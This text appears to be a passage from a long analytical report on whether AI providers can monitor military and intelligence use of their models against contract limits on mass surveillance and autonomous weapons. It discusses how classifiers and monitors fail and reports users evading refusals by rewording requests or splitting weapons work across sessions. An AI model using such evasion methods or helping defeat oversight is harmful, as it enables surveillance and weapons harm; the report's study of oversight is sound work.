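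A provider that can't read the logs has to ask people who can, but other companies have now seen from Anthropic's case that asking a contractor may lead the government to treat them as a risk. Michael later said that one of his reasons for treating Anthropic as a risk was a question that an unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a software vendor, apparently in the same conversation. The California court noted that the government's records did not show what had concerned the executive, and that Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use in question.

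Anthropic's confidence in February is therefore weak evidence that the Pentagon complied. Amodei also told the Pentagon that he knew of no military operation that the usage restrictions had obstructed. He could have said the same whether every user had obeyed the restrictions or some had quietly ignored them.

Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a red line. Anthropic denies seeking any role in approving operations. Even on Michael's account, the company would have had advance notice only of the uses the Pentagon chose to call about.

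### OpenAI's claim that it can verify

OpenAI says it can see much more. It bases its claim that it can "independently verify" compliance with its red lines on a cloud-only deployment, its own classifiers and its cleared staff. It also says it keeps "full discretion" over its "safety stack", meaning the classifiers and other safeguards around the model.

Running the model in the cloud helps OpenAI detect prohibited uses, but it isn't enough by itself. All cloud requests go to a known group of servers, where a classifier can examine each one, whereas requests to a model on a drone may never leave the drone.

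OpenAI's classifiers can help it detect prohibited uses only if someone who works for OpenAI receives the results. Claude Gov also had a monitor, but Anthropic couldn't see its scores. OpenAI says it will run and update its classifiers, which suggests that it can see what they flag. It has not explained who reads the alerts or whether that person may read the prompts that triggered them.

Anyone reviewing flagged requests also needs enough access to investigate them. Suppose a classifier flags a request to match 400 people's names with location records from their phones. Whether the request crosses a red line depends on whether the people are Americans, where the records came from and how the analyst intends to use the result. The answers may be in databases and legal files that OpenAI's staff have no permission to open. A cleared researcher who did find a breach would then have to tell someone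 with the authority to end the contract, and secrecy rules may forbid that.

The wording of OpenAI's contract makes verification even harder. The March 2 amendment prohibits "deliberate" tracking or monitoring of Americans, so OpenAI would have to establish the user's intent. The weapons clause applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, so OpenAI would have to know which rules governed a particular operation. The easiest term to check is a promise that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency will not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. OpenAI could tell from account and billing records whether one of these agencies had an account, but not whether someone in another office had passed it the model's output.

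OpenAI also needs to keep control of its classifiers. If a classifier can block a request, the government could argue that each update needs government approval under NSPM-11, the White House memorandum on AI in national security. OpenAI would then not have full discretion over its classifiers.

OpenAI also relies on the cloud-only arrangement to rule out fully autonomous weapons. The Decoder reported that Anthropic considered the same safeguard during its negotiations and rejected it. Drones in combat zones can connect to distant data centers, and the Pentagon is trying to move its cloud computing closer to the battlefield. A drone that depends on such a connection may be less useful when an enemy jams the signal, but while it is connected, a model running in a Virginia data center could still choose its target. The location of OpenAI's servers therefore doesn't prove that nobody uses the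 model to direct weapons.

According to the California court, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, written on the day OpenAI reached its agreement. His company had just lost the same customer, so he was not neutral, but it did have experience with classified deployment.

OpenAI may well be able to catch some obvious breaches, such as a prompt that asks for surveillance of American protesters. Verifying that no breach has occurred is much harder, because OpenAI would have to examine all the relevant use and miss very little. It has published no evidence that it can do either.

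### What the released contracts show

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract papers through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, including OpenAI's February 27 amendment for classified networks. The "System Oversight" section, which would be the natural place to explain who can inspect what, is blacked out. Its heading shows that the contract addresses oversight, but not whether OpenAI oversees the Pentagon's use, the Pentagon oversees OpenAI's system, or both.

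The papers released so far for Google and xAI contain no such section. This is weak evidence of what those companies agreed to, because the government had not yet produced their contracts for classified networks when The Intercept published its report.

Another document, an updated version of OpenAI's contract, led to a dispute about refusals. According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, it described "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security that would "have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper that OpenAI and the government signed on February 6 indicated that OpenAI had agreed to an update with the same version number.

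OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the language and that the final contract did not contain it. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon at first confirmed that the document was the signed version. The lawyer withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and said days later that the document was not the final version. A Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of the papers it received was labeled a draft. The government promised to provide the correct version but gave no date. The February 27 amendment has a section with the same title as the one containing the disputed phrase, and the government also redacted that section's text.

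The clause matters for detection as well as prevention. A refusal in the log is a fairly clear sign that someone asked for something questionable. A model trained to refuse very little would leave few of these signs, so the provider would have to rely more on its classifiers. Based on the available evidence, the Pentagon wanted such a model at some point, but it is unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed to supply one.

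### Google's classified agreement

Google signed its agreement in late April 2026, one day after hundreds of its employees urged it to refuse. The Next Web reported that the employees asked Google in a letter to reject all classified work, because the company could not monitor or limit the use of its tools on air-gapped networks. Otherwise, they wrote, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Space War reported that more than 20 directors and vice presidents signed the letter, and quoted an unnamed organizer who called classified workloads "by definition opaque".

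Google's agreement with the Pentagon allows "any lawful government purpose", as The Next Web reported, and its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are only advisory. The contract language quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasted the agreement with OpenAI's claim of full discretion, citing The Information's report that Google had agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, publicly criticized the lack of a veto and the promise to modify filters.

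If the reports are right, the Pentagon can ask Google to loosen the filters that would otherwise catch a prohibited use. Google would at least know which change the Pentagon had requested. For example, if the Pentagon asked Google to stop the model from refusing questions about tracking individuals, Google would have some idea of what the Pentagon planned to do, but wouldn't know whom it was tracking.

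The employees' objection is strongest for a copy of the model on an air-gapped network that Google does not run. But Google told Reuters that it provides access to its commercial models "including on Google infrastructure", according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Where Google operates the servers, it doesn't have to go through a separate cloud company to reach the logs. Its cleared staff might be able to see a lot, unless the contract prevents them from looking. It is unclear from the public reports whether it does.

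Google knows more about the intended use when a customer asks it to build something specific. In February, it dropped out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web. The company knew what the contest was for and could decline. A customer that buys general access to Gemini doesn't have to explain each project in advance.

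### What cleared staff can learn

Employees with security clearances could notice things that no classifier would, as TD Bank's branch workers saw what its software missed. An engineer who works alongside a military unit might see an analyst copy a model's output into a targeting program, or hear an officer explain why the unit wants a list of names.

OpenAI's contract provides for this kind of presence. Its engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that direct American operations around the world, according to The Intercept. The original agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI also let the Pentagon brief the companies on its missions, its plans for AI and the uses it wants to test. A provider could learn a lot about intended uses from these briefings, but the Pentagon decides what goes into them.

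An engineer embedded with a unit is there to make the system work. The unit controls which rooms the engineer can enter and which files the engineer can open, since a clearance alone doesn't entitle anyone to see everything classified at that level. A unit that wanted to hide a prohibited use could give that work to someone else. The engineer may also be reluctant to accuse colleagues, and the engineer's employer has a large contract to protect.

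A security clearance does not guarantee that a provider can see how its model is used. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and some of the company's staff also held clearances, but Anthropic had no direct visibility into how the Pentagon used Claude Gov. OpenAI's cleared staff will be able to see more only if the company's contract gives them access to the logs or they happen to be present where the model is being used. OpenAI has not said how many cleared staff it has.

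### Devices, open models and the full range

On an edge device, the operator controls any records. The device may store prompts and outputs until someone retrieves them, or the operator may set it to keep nothing. If an enemy shoots down a drone, its logs may be lost.

Developers of open-weight models usually have even less information, because they may have no contract with the user and no account to bill. Anyone with a copy can remove the filters or retrain the model to stop refusing. If a cloud company hosts an open model, it holds the records, but the developer has no more right to see them than any other outsider.

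The table shows what each party holds in each kind of deployment. "Not public" marks details that neither the companies nor the government has disclosed.

| Deployment | Prompts, outputs and logs | Alerts or risk scores | Billing records | Who can change the model or filters | What the provider can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own commercial service | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | All requests and responses, unless it has agreed not to keep them |
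| Another company's commercial cloud (Bedrock) | AWS and the customer | AWS | AWS | Provider supplies new models; AWS runs its own abuse checks | Little, unless the terms require sharing, as they did for two Claude models in June 2026 |
| Unclassified government cloud (GenAI.mil) | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public; depends on who runs the servers and on the contract |
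| Classified cloud, OpenAI | Not public | OpenAI runs the classifiers, by its own account | Not public | OpenAI, by its own account | Enough to verify its red lines, according to OpenAI; the oversight terms are secret |
| Classified work, Google | Not public | Not public | Not public | Google, which reportedly must adjust filters at the government's request | Not public; possibly more where Google runs the servers |
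| Contractor's platform (Claude Gov) | The Pentagon and its contractors | Recorded, but Anthropic cannot access them | Not public | Anthropic before delivery; afterward, replacements need government approval | No direct view of use; only what partners, cleared staff or the Pentagon pass on |
| Customer's own servers | Customer | Customer, if it runs a monitor | Provider may have only a contract or license invoice | Customer controls the running copy | Nothing without the customer's help |
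| Edge device | Device and its operator | Operator, if a monitor exists | Seller of the device or software | Operator or manufacturer | Usually nothing until someone retrieves and shares the logs |
| Open-weight model | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it, if anyone monitors it | None, or a hosting company | Anyone with a copy | Nothing, and often not even who has a copy |

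## Whether a prohibited use shows in the text

Even a provider that had every prompt and output from a classified network, and staff with the security clearances and time to read them, which Anthropic lacked, could not always tell from the text whether a use broke the contract. Much of the contract language depends on facts an analyst has no reason to type, such as where the data came from or who approves a strike.

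### The surveillance clauses

The contract language that OpenAI published on February 28 lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". The main limit on surveillance rules out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities", which are the Fourth Amendment, two intelligence statutes, a presidential order on intelligence and the Pentagon's own directives. The word "unconstrained" makes this limit weak, because a program that needs a supervisor's signature and deletes its data after five years has some constraints. Someone reading the logs might see the monitoring but not the constraints, which would be in a manual or a legal memo.

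After users and employees protested, the parties added two clauses on March 2. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The new language bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The Pentagon also says it understands this to rule out "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of these people, including with personal data bought from companies. This is an improvement, since bought data was the loophole Amodei had complained about.

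But "intentionally" and "deliberate" describe a state of mind. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) points out that the government generally describes its collection of Americans' data as incidental to a search for something else. Its example is US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only 1% of the users were Americans, the military was collecting the locations of nearly a million Americans, arguably without "deliberate" tracking of any of them.

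The word "surveillance" is also ambiguous. According to Laperruque, the government has long maintained that surveillance means collecting data, not searching data it already holds. On that reading, an analyst could have a model sort through location records the government already holds without conducting surveillance. The amendment's reference to the "use" of bought data suggests a broader meaning, but the published text doesn't define "tracking" or "monitoring". The digital rights group EFF also objected to the opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws", because of how the government interprets those laws.

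In American surveillance law, "U.S. persons" generally means citizens and lawful permanent residents, plus some companies and associations. An Indian engineer working in Ohio on a temporary visa is usually not a U.S. person, though watching her there would be domestic surveillance in the ordinary sense.

Anthropic's limit has fewer conditions. Amodei objected to "mass domestic surveillance" whether or not it was legal, and supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. Someone checking for a breach wouldn't have to prove intent or illegality, but would have to know whether the people being watched were Americans and how many there were. Neither company's published wording gives a number at which surveillance becomes "mass".

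### The weapons clauses

OpenAI's public red line is that nobody may use its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", and a spokesperson told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects this. Under the narrower clause that OpenAI published, the model will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Staff enforcing the red line would flag any use of the model to direct such a weapon, but to enforce the clause they would first have to check whether those rules require human control.

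The contract cites one of these rules by name, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

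The directive allows autonomous weapons and doesn't require a person to approve each strike. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the Pentagon for keeping that phrase from the 2012 version without making it clearer. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and senior officials must approve them again before they go into use. Exempt weapons include supervised systems that shoot down incoming missiles over a base. The directive doesn't cover autonomous cyber weapons.

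A weapon could therefore fire without a person authorizing the shot and still comply with the directive. OpenAI's staff would need to know the type of weapon, its mission and possibly its approval history to decide whether the company's model had directed it in breach of the contract. The contract also cites the directive's requirement for rigorous testing, and a prompt wouldn't show whether the weapon had passed its tests.

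The rules may also change. OpenAI says its contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies as they stood at signing. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, compared the published language with Supreme Court precedent and concluded that this reading appears to be wrong. If so, the Pentagon could permit a use that is now a breach by rewriting its policy, even if the prompts stayed the same.

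Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons is also simpler, because it depends on whether a person approves the strike. Amodei described these weapons as ones that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both choosing and attacking targets. He called partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy".

### The facts that decide a breach

Taken together, the clauses depend on five facts, which the government often records somewhere other than in a prompt:

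- **Nationality and legal status.** Surveillance of a foreigner abroad is ordinary intelligence work. A phone number or an email address doesn't reliably show whether its owner is a U.S. person, and the analyst may not know either.
- **Scale.** Looking into one suspected spy is different from profiling a city. A provider can count the names in a prompt, but not the names that the customer's software processes without the model.
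- **Legal authority.** The same location records could come from a court order, a foreign intelligence program or a data broker. The authority is usually in a case file or a purchase contract.
- **The user's intent.** OpenAI's amendment depends on it, and users rarely explain why they want a summary.
- **Human approval.** An officer may approve a strike by radio, on paper or in another program, after the model has finished its part.

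### What agencies can lawfully buy

Legal authority is especially hard to judge from text because the government considers so much bulk data on Americans lawful to buy. Brokers gather data from phone apps, websites, credit bureaus and public records, build profiles of individuals and sell them, according to a brief supporting Anthropic that the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed with their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026). Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, said that the material on sale would "kind of knock your socks off" and would be top secret if spies had collected it.

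The Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged in a 2021 memo that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. It stored the American records in a separate database, which analysts could search with only internal approval. Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, a tool that lets a user draw a shape on a map, see the tracked phones inside it and trace where else one of them has been. Five parts of the Pentagon, including the National Security Agency, have bought access to "netflow" records, which can reveal the websites a person visits.

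American privacy law mostly restricts how the government can demand data and puts few limits on buying it. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires a warrant, court order or subpoena to get certain data from communications companies, but it doesn't cover brokers. The Pentagon maintains that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) doesn't cover purchases either. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that the government needed a warrant to get seven days of a suspect's phone-location records. The Defense Intelligence Agency considers that decision "narrow" and says it doesn't address purchases. According to Laperruque, no independent court has ruled on whether the purchases are legal. Fortune (2026) called the legality of large-scale analysis of Americans' data "murky".

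The ACLU and CDT are advocacy groups, and the government would dispute their view that the law offers almost no protection. But their account of the purchases is hard to dismiss because it relies heavily on the government's own memos and letters.

The brief also describes how officials have stretched ordinary words. For nearly a decade, the government collected records of almost every American phone call under a law that covered records "relevant" to an investigation. Another program may "target" only foreigners abroad. Under it, the government collects hundreds of millions of communications a year, including those of Americans in contact with the nearly 300,000 targets. The agencies often keep the Americans' communications and search them later.

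These practices make it harder to detect a breach of OpenAI's terms. A monitor that looked for illegal surveillance would seldom find a clear case, since officials could usually point to a legal theory. If it looked for Americans' data instead, it would find that data constantly, mixed in with foreign data that the Pentagon is allowed to analyze. Anthropic has a similar problem. The ACLU and CDT cite a New York Times report suggesting that the company did not object to its tools being used on data collected under FISA, which can include Americans' messages.

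### The argument from missing facts

The case against relying on text can be set out in four steps:

1. A monitor sees only the text and data that pass through the model.
2. Whether an end use breaches the contract depends on the five facts above.
3. Those facts are often missing from the text and data.
4. Therefore, the text and data often cannot settle whether a use is a breach.

The first premise is close to a definition. The second follows from the contract language, but it would fail for a rule about content, such as a ban on writing malware, because the output itself can break the rule. Most of the disagreement is about the third. Nobody has published a sample of classified prompts, so outsiders can't know how often the facts are missing, and "often" is a judgment based on what analysts would plausibly need to type.

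If the third premise holds, a better classifier won't solve the problem. When 50 of 1,000 requests with identical text serve a prohibited use, a monitor that flags every request raises 950 false alerts, and one that flags none misses all 50 breaches. A monitor could flag some at random, but even a more capable one couldn't choose better than chance, because the input is the same every time. This is worse than the base rate problem banks face, which better software can reduce. Telling the requests apart requires more information, such as a case file or an honest answer from the analyst. Government officials who audit surveillance searches can often get both.

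### Three invented cases

**Summarizing phone-location records.** An analyst gives the model 50,000 rows of data on 3,000 phones and asks where each phone spends the night and which phones are often together. Each row has a device number, a time and coordinates in San Diego.

A monitor could tell that the data is domestic, that 3,000 is a large number, and that most phones in San Diego belong to Americans. But the text would be the same whether the phones belonged to people who attended a protest or to sailors at the naval base who had volunteered for a test of what a foreign spy could learn by buying the same data. The rows contain no names, but another program could add them later. A provider would have good reason to ask the Pentagon about this request, but it couldn't call it a breach without an answer.

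If the coordinates were in Karachi, a breach would be much less likely. An analyst could still be following an American who lives there.

**Ranking a target list.** A military program prompts the model to rank 60 possible targets by military importance, giving each target's coordinates, a description and an estimate of how many civilians are nearby. An officer then studies the ranking, rejects a third of the targets and approves the rest one by one. If the program instead sent the top ten straight to armed drones, the model would receive the same prompt and return the same ranking. The list could also come from a training exercise with an imaginary enemy.

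Both companies' terms permit the version with the officer, as long as the operation is lawful. The Department of Defense counts identifying and prioritizing targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon if an operator keeps control over which to attack. The version with the drones would breach Anthropic's limit, and it would also breach OpenAI's if a rule required human control.

The prompt might indicate a prohibited use. Under the directive, an operator can select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too general to count as a selection. An instruction to attack every tank of that model would suggest that the machine was selecting the targets.

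A record of human approval can also mislead. Laperruque warns of systems that keep a human in the loop "in name only", and cites Lavender, an Israeli system that generated targets for people to review. The reviewers spent less than a minute on each target, and one account described the human role as "a stamp of approval". A log of those reviews could still have recorded a human decision for every target.

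A programmer asks the model for a script that matches records in two database tables by phone number and date of birth and saves the matches to a third. The model writes 30 lines of code.

Here the monitor has almost no evidence of what the code is for. The tables could hold a military hospital's appointments and billing records, or a broker's location data and a list of people who signed a petition. The programmer never has to show the model any records. The code works equally well on ten people or 300 million, and it can run every night for years without another request to the model, so the provider would see only one ordinary programming question.

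There may be no breach to detect at the time of the request. The programmer might write the script for the hospital, and a colleague in another office might find it a year later and use it on the petition. A monitor could have caught the later use only by watching the databases.

### Targeting in Iran

Of the three cases, the target list is the closest to a reported use. US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" in the American attack on Iran that began at the end of February 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Olson (2026) in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* Three people familiar with Maven, the Palantir system in which Claude was embedded, said the system was helping provide real-time targeting and target prioritization, according to a Washington Post account republished by The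 News. American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

Neither of Anthropic's limits prohibited this use as reported, and Amodei had listed operational planning among Claude's uses with evident pride. Those terms allow Claude to help an officer choose a target, though this may make some of Anthropic's customers uncomfortable.

The head of Central Command, Adm. Brad Cooper, said in a video quoted by DefenseScoop that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". If that was true throughout the campaign, a classifier that perfectly recognized requests to identify targets could have raised thousands of alerts without finding one breach of the weapons limit. To find a breach, a provider would need evidence that no human had approved a strike, and that evidence would be in the strike records.

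Cooper's statement is a general assurance from the commander in charge, so it doesn't prove that officers reviewed each target carefully. Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that AI had greatly shortened the time between identifying a target and destroying it. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but officers could still have reviewed every target, because many can work at once and planners may have picked some targets long before the war. The prompts wouldn't show how long an officer spent on a decision.

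The harm a strike causes doesn't establish whether the use was prohibited either. A strike that a person had approved could kill civilians, or even violate the laws of war, without breaching either of Anthropic's two limits. An unlawful strike would fall outside OpenAI's "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI's staff would have to judge from a chat log whether the strike broke the laws of war.

### What the rest of the record can reveal

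Single prompts make the problem look harder than it sometimes is. A provider with full access would also have the surrounding records, and these can reveal a great deal:

- Volume. One request for a profile of a person says little, but two million requests in the same format look like a mass program.
- System instructions. These are standing directions that a developer gives the model before any user types. They often describe the job, and a developer might write that the model is helping a base security office screen protest organizers.
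- Database fields. A table with columns for Social Security numbers and state voter registration is almost certainly about people in the United States.
- Tool calls. These are the requests a model sends to other software, for example to search a database or give an order to a machine. When a model works as an agent, carrying out a long job through such calls, its log may contain most of the job.

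This objection is strong, especially for Anthropic's ban on mass domestic surveillance. Whether a use breaks that ban depends mainly on scale and nationality, and both can show up in data volume and database fields. The provider doesn't need to know whether buying the data was legal or what the analyst intended. If an agent attaches names to the location records of every phone in Ohio, a competent reader of the logs should be able to recognize the breach.

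The records could also expose a model that controls a weapon itself. Suppose the log shows the model ranking targets and then, two seconds later, calling a tool that orders a drone to attack, with no human message in between. The provider would have strong evidence of a fully autonomous weapon, though it would need to rule out a simulation and check that the drone's software didn't ask an operator for approval. Tool calls could also help the provider detect violations of OpenAI's third red line, on high-stakes automated decisions. If a system scores citizens and cuts off their benefits through tool calls, the log would record those actions. If the system only produces scores, a person might still be making the decisions.

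Text is less helpful for enforcing OpenAI's ban on intentional surveillance, because the provider needs evidence of intent. A system instruction may state the purpose outright. Otherwise, the provider has to infer intent from a pattern of use. For example, if an analyst searched for the same American journalist every day for a month, the matches would probably not be accidental.

Users may also be more candid than the argument from missing facts assumes. People who use a public chatbot for fraud have reason to hide it, and providers still catch some of them. A military analyst who believes, along with a supervisor, that searching purchased data is legal has no reason to hide the task and may describe it plainly. OpenAI could then see what the analyst was doing and still have to argue with the Pentagon about whether it counted as "surveillance".

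The extra records help least with the clauses that depend on legal authority. These include the clause on "unconstrained monitoring", the limit on autonomous weapons where the rules require human control, and the ban on using the system for domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act", which restricts the use of soldiers as police. To judge whether a use broke one of these clauses, the provider would need to know which rules applied and how government lawyers had interpreted them, sometimes in secret memos. The records also do little for the database script, because the programmer copies it and uses it outside the model.

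Even a complete log with nothing suspicious in it can't rule out a breach, because the log would look the same if an officer had stopped approving strikes or a script had moved to another office.

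## What monitoring of commercial services has caught

On its own commercial service, a provider has the records it lacks on most classified networks. Anthropic and OpenAI have used these records to catch people tracking warships, writing missile guidance software and designing systems to spy on dissidents. These cases are the best public evidence that a provider with full access can detect weapons and surveillance work. They are weaker evidence about military customers, because many of the people caught were in countries where the provider doesn't offer its models.

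### How providers look for misuse

The first check is usually a classifier that runs while the model is working. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an investigation that began in May 2026, when a classifier for biological risks blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed altering the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily. It also mentioned a military research institute, which worried Anthropic's staff enough to look further. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

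A classifier that examines one exchange at a time can miss a harm that only appears across thousands of them. In April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 fake people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 real people over two weeks. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary companion app. According to Anthropic, nobody could have seen the deception from a single exchange.

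Anthropic has described a method called hierarchical summarization, in which a model summarizes each conversation and then summarizes groups of those summaries. This can help a reviewer see that thousands of conversations follow the same script without reading each one.

Providers also look at the account itself, including where its traffic comes from, when its owner works and what other accounts share its connection. OpenAI linked one group of accounts to China partly because the users wrote in Chinese and kept mainland business hours (*Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, 2025). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent fraudulent messages. Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers and disguised their location to get access to Claude, but then carelessly told it where they worked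 and what their jobs were.

Human investigators combine these clues. Many of the requests they see, such as translating text or fixing code, could be either harmless or part of a crime, so OpenAI judges "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

Some leads come from outside the provider. OpenAI banned a group of accounts that may have been connected to a Cambodian scam after a tip from Meta, and Anthropic found a Kenyan operation that was mass-producing political posts after a tip from OpenAI. One scam ring texted an OpenAI investigator.

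A provider would have much less of this help on a classified network, even if it could read the logs. Every user would be a legitimate customer on an approved computer, so an account's location and working hours would reveal little. Meta couldn't send a tip either, because the output would never appear on Facebook.

### Tracking the US Navy

Someone with an account linked to Iran used Claude to develop recommendations for targeting US naval forces in the region. With Claude's help, the user built a program that gathered public information and compiled it into what Anthropic calls targeting handbooks. The material included the names of American personnel, taken from captions on military photographs, and the identifying codes that ships and aircraft broadcast. The user also had scripts for searching commercial satellite images and a list of public websites that exposed naval movements. Claude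 also cataloged known security flaws in satellite terminals and other shipboard equipment for the user.

The same account was used to develop software for the Iranian state. One project was a domestic surveillance platform that would combine license-plate readers with equipment for intercepting mobile phone identifiers.

Anthropic banned the account and shared what it knew with government authorities. It has not said how it detected the user or how long the work had gone on. The user had already compiled at least some of the handbook material, so some of the help came before the ban.

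This case depended heavily on who the user was, because anyone in Iran was breaking Anthropic's rules just by using Claude. An American intelligence officer tracking Iranian ships could give Claude almost the same instructions, and Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allows foreign intelligence analysis. On the Pentagon's networks, Anthropic would have to tell permitted work from prohibited work without relying on the user's location.

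### Missiles, drones and a national surveillance system

Anthropic gives a fuller account of a group in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic version. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in place of software engineers. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once and had one write code, another do research and a third review the code.

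Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests. But the members hid what the software was for, spread the work over many sessions, and got enough help to develop guidance software. They also test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours they asked Claude to work out why.

Anthropic says it found the group during its internal investigations into suspected weapons development, but does not say what the first clue was or when the group had started. A question about why a rocket had just failed would be an unusually clear sign, but by then the group was already testing hardware. It had also built simulation software that works without Claude, which it could keep using after the ban.

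In a Russian case closer to Anthropic's red line on autonomous weapons, a small team of freelancers used Claude Code to write software for a swarm of attack drones. A small language model on board could choose targets, including people, and order a detonation without a human decision. The team ran the swarm in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards.

The team opened its accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and began the weapons work in mid-May. Anthropic's report covers activity the company disrupted through August, so the work lasted at most about three and a half months. Anthropic connected nine accounts to the team, which had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work.

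This case shows that a prohibited purpose can appear in the text, at least while someone is building a weapon. Claude was helping to write a design that left out the human decision. Use of the finished weapon would be harder to detect, because the drone would run a different model and Anthropic would receive no record of the drone's strikes.

These cases may become more common as models improve. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that a year earlier the models would have been worse at improving drone or missile software, in an interview quoted in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

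One case involved mass domestic surveillance in Mali. A single Claude subscriber, probably a consultant working with the state intelligence service, used the model to build a platform for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. The platform could write an intelligence file on any phone number, and the subscriber had the warrant requirement for this feature removed from the design.

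In this case, the conversations showed the scale of the surveillance, whom it covered and how the system would get around the courts, details that prompts often leave out. Anthropic banned the subscriber, but the platform was already running on its owner's computers with a different model, so the ban stopped only further design work.

Anthropic is fairly open about what its safeguards missed in other surveillance cases. Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest for a Chinese user, but the user reworded the request and got guidance that named 10 private citizens for "control", which could mean coercive questioning or close monitoring. In a related case, Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. Claude also refused explicit requests from two Iranian units to profile people, but helped with much of the software they needed to do it.

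### OpenAI's bans on surveillance designers

OpenAI's cases mostly involve people who used ChatGPT to plan or advertise surveillance systems that would run on something else. In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning a group of accounts it named "Peer Review". The users wrote what looked like sales pitches for a tool that would scan social media for political discussion, especially calls to protest about human rights in China. They claimed to have used it to send real-time reports on protests in the West to Chinese security services.

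One user in the group also asked ChatGPT to fix code that appeared to belong to the tool. The code most often named Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, as the model for the analysis. OpenAI saw no sign that the tool ran on OpenAI's models, and it could not see whether anyone had used the code.

OpenAI reported two similar bans that October. One user wanted promotional materials and project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client, that would look for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. Another, probably connected to a government entity, wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records to warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring.

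OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a more recent case. A group of users whose vocabulary resembled that of Chinese police asked ChatGPT for the concept of a system that would collect posts by "key persons", analyze their videos and send out risk warnings. ChatGPT replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but no ideas for collecting it.

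These users were easier to detect because they explained what they were doing. Anyone writing a sales pitch has to describe the product, and anyone proposing a system to a security agency has to specify whom it will watch. An analyst who already has a working system doesn't need to write either document. OpenAI calls its October findings "a limited snapshot" and hasn't said what first drew its attention to these users or how long they had been active.

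A case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows how much a provider can miss even after refusing a request. A user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. OpenAI learned more because the user also had ChatGPT edit status reports on operations of this kind. The reports suggested that the police had gone ahead with the campaign without ChatGPT. They described an effort that involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and that partly used AI models the police ran themselves.

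### Microsoft and Unit 8200

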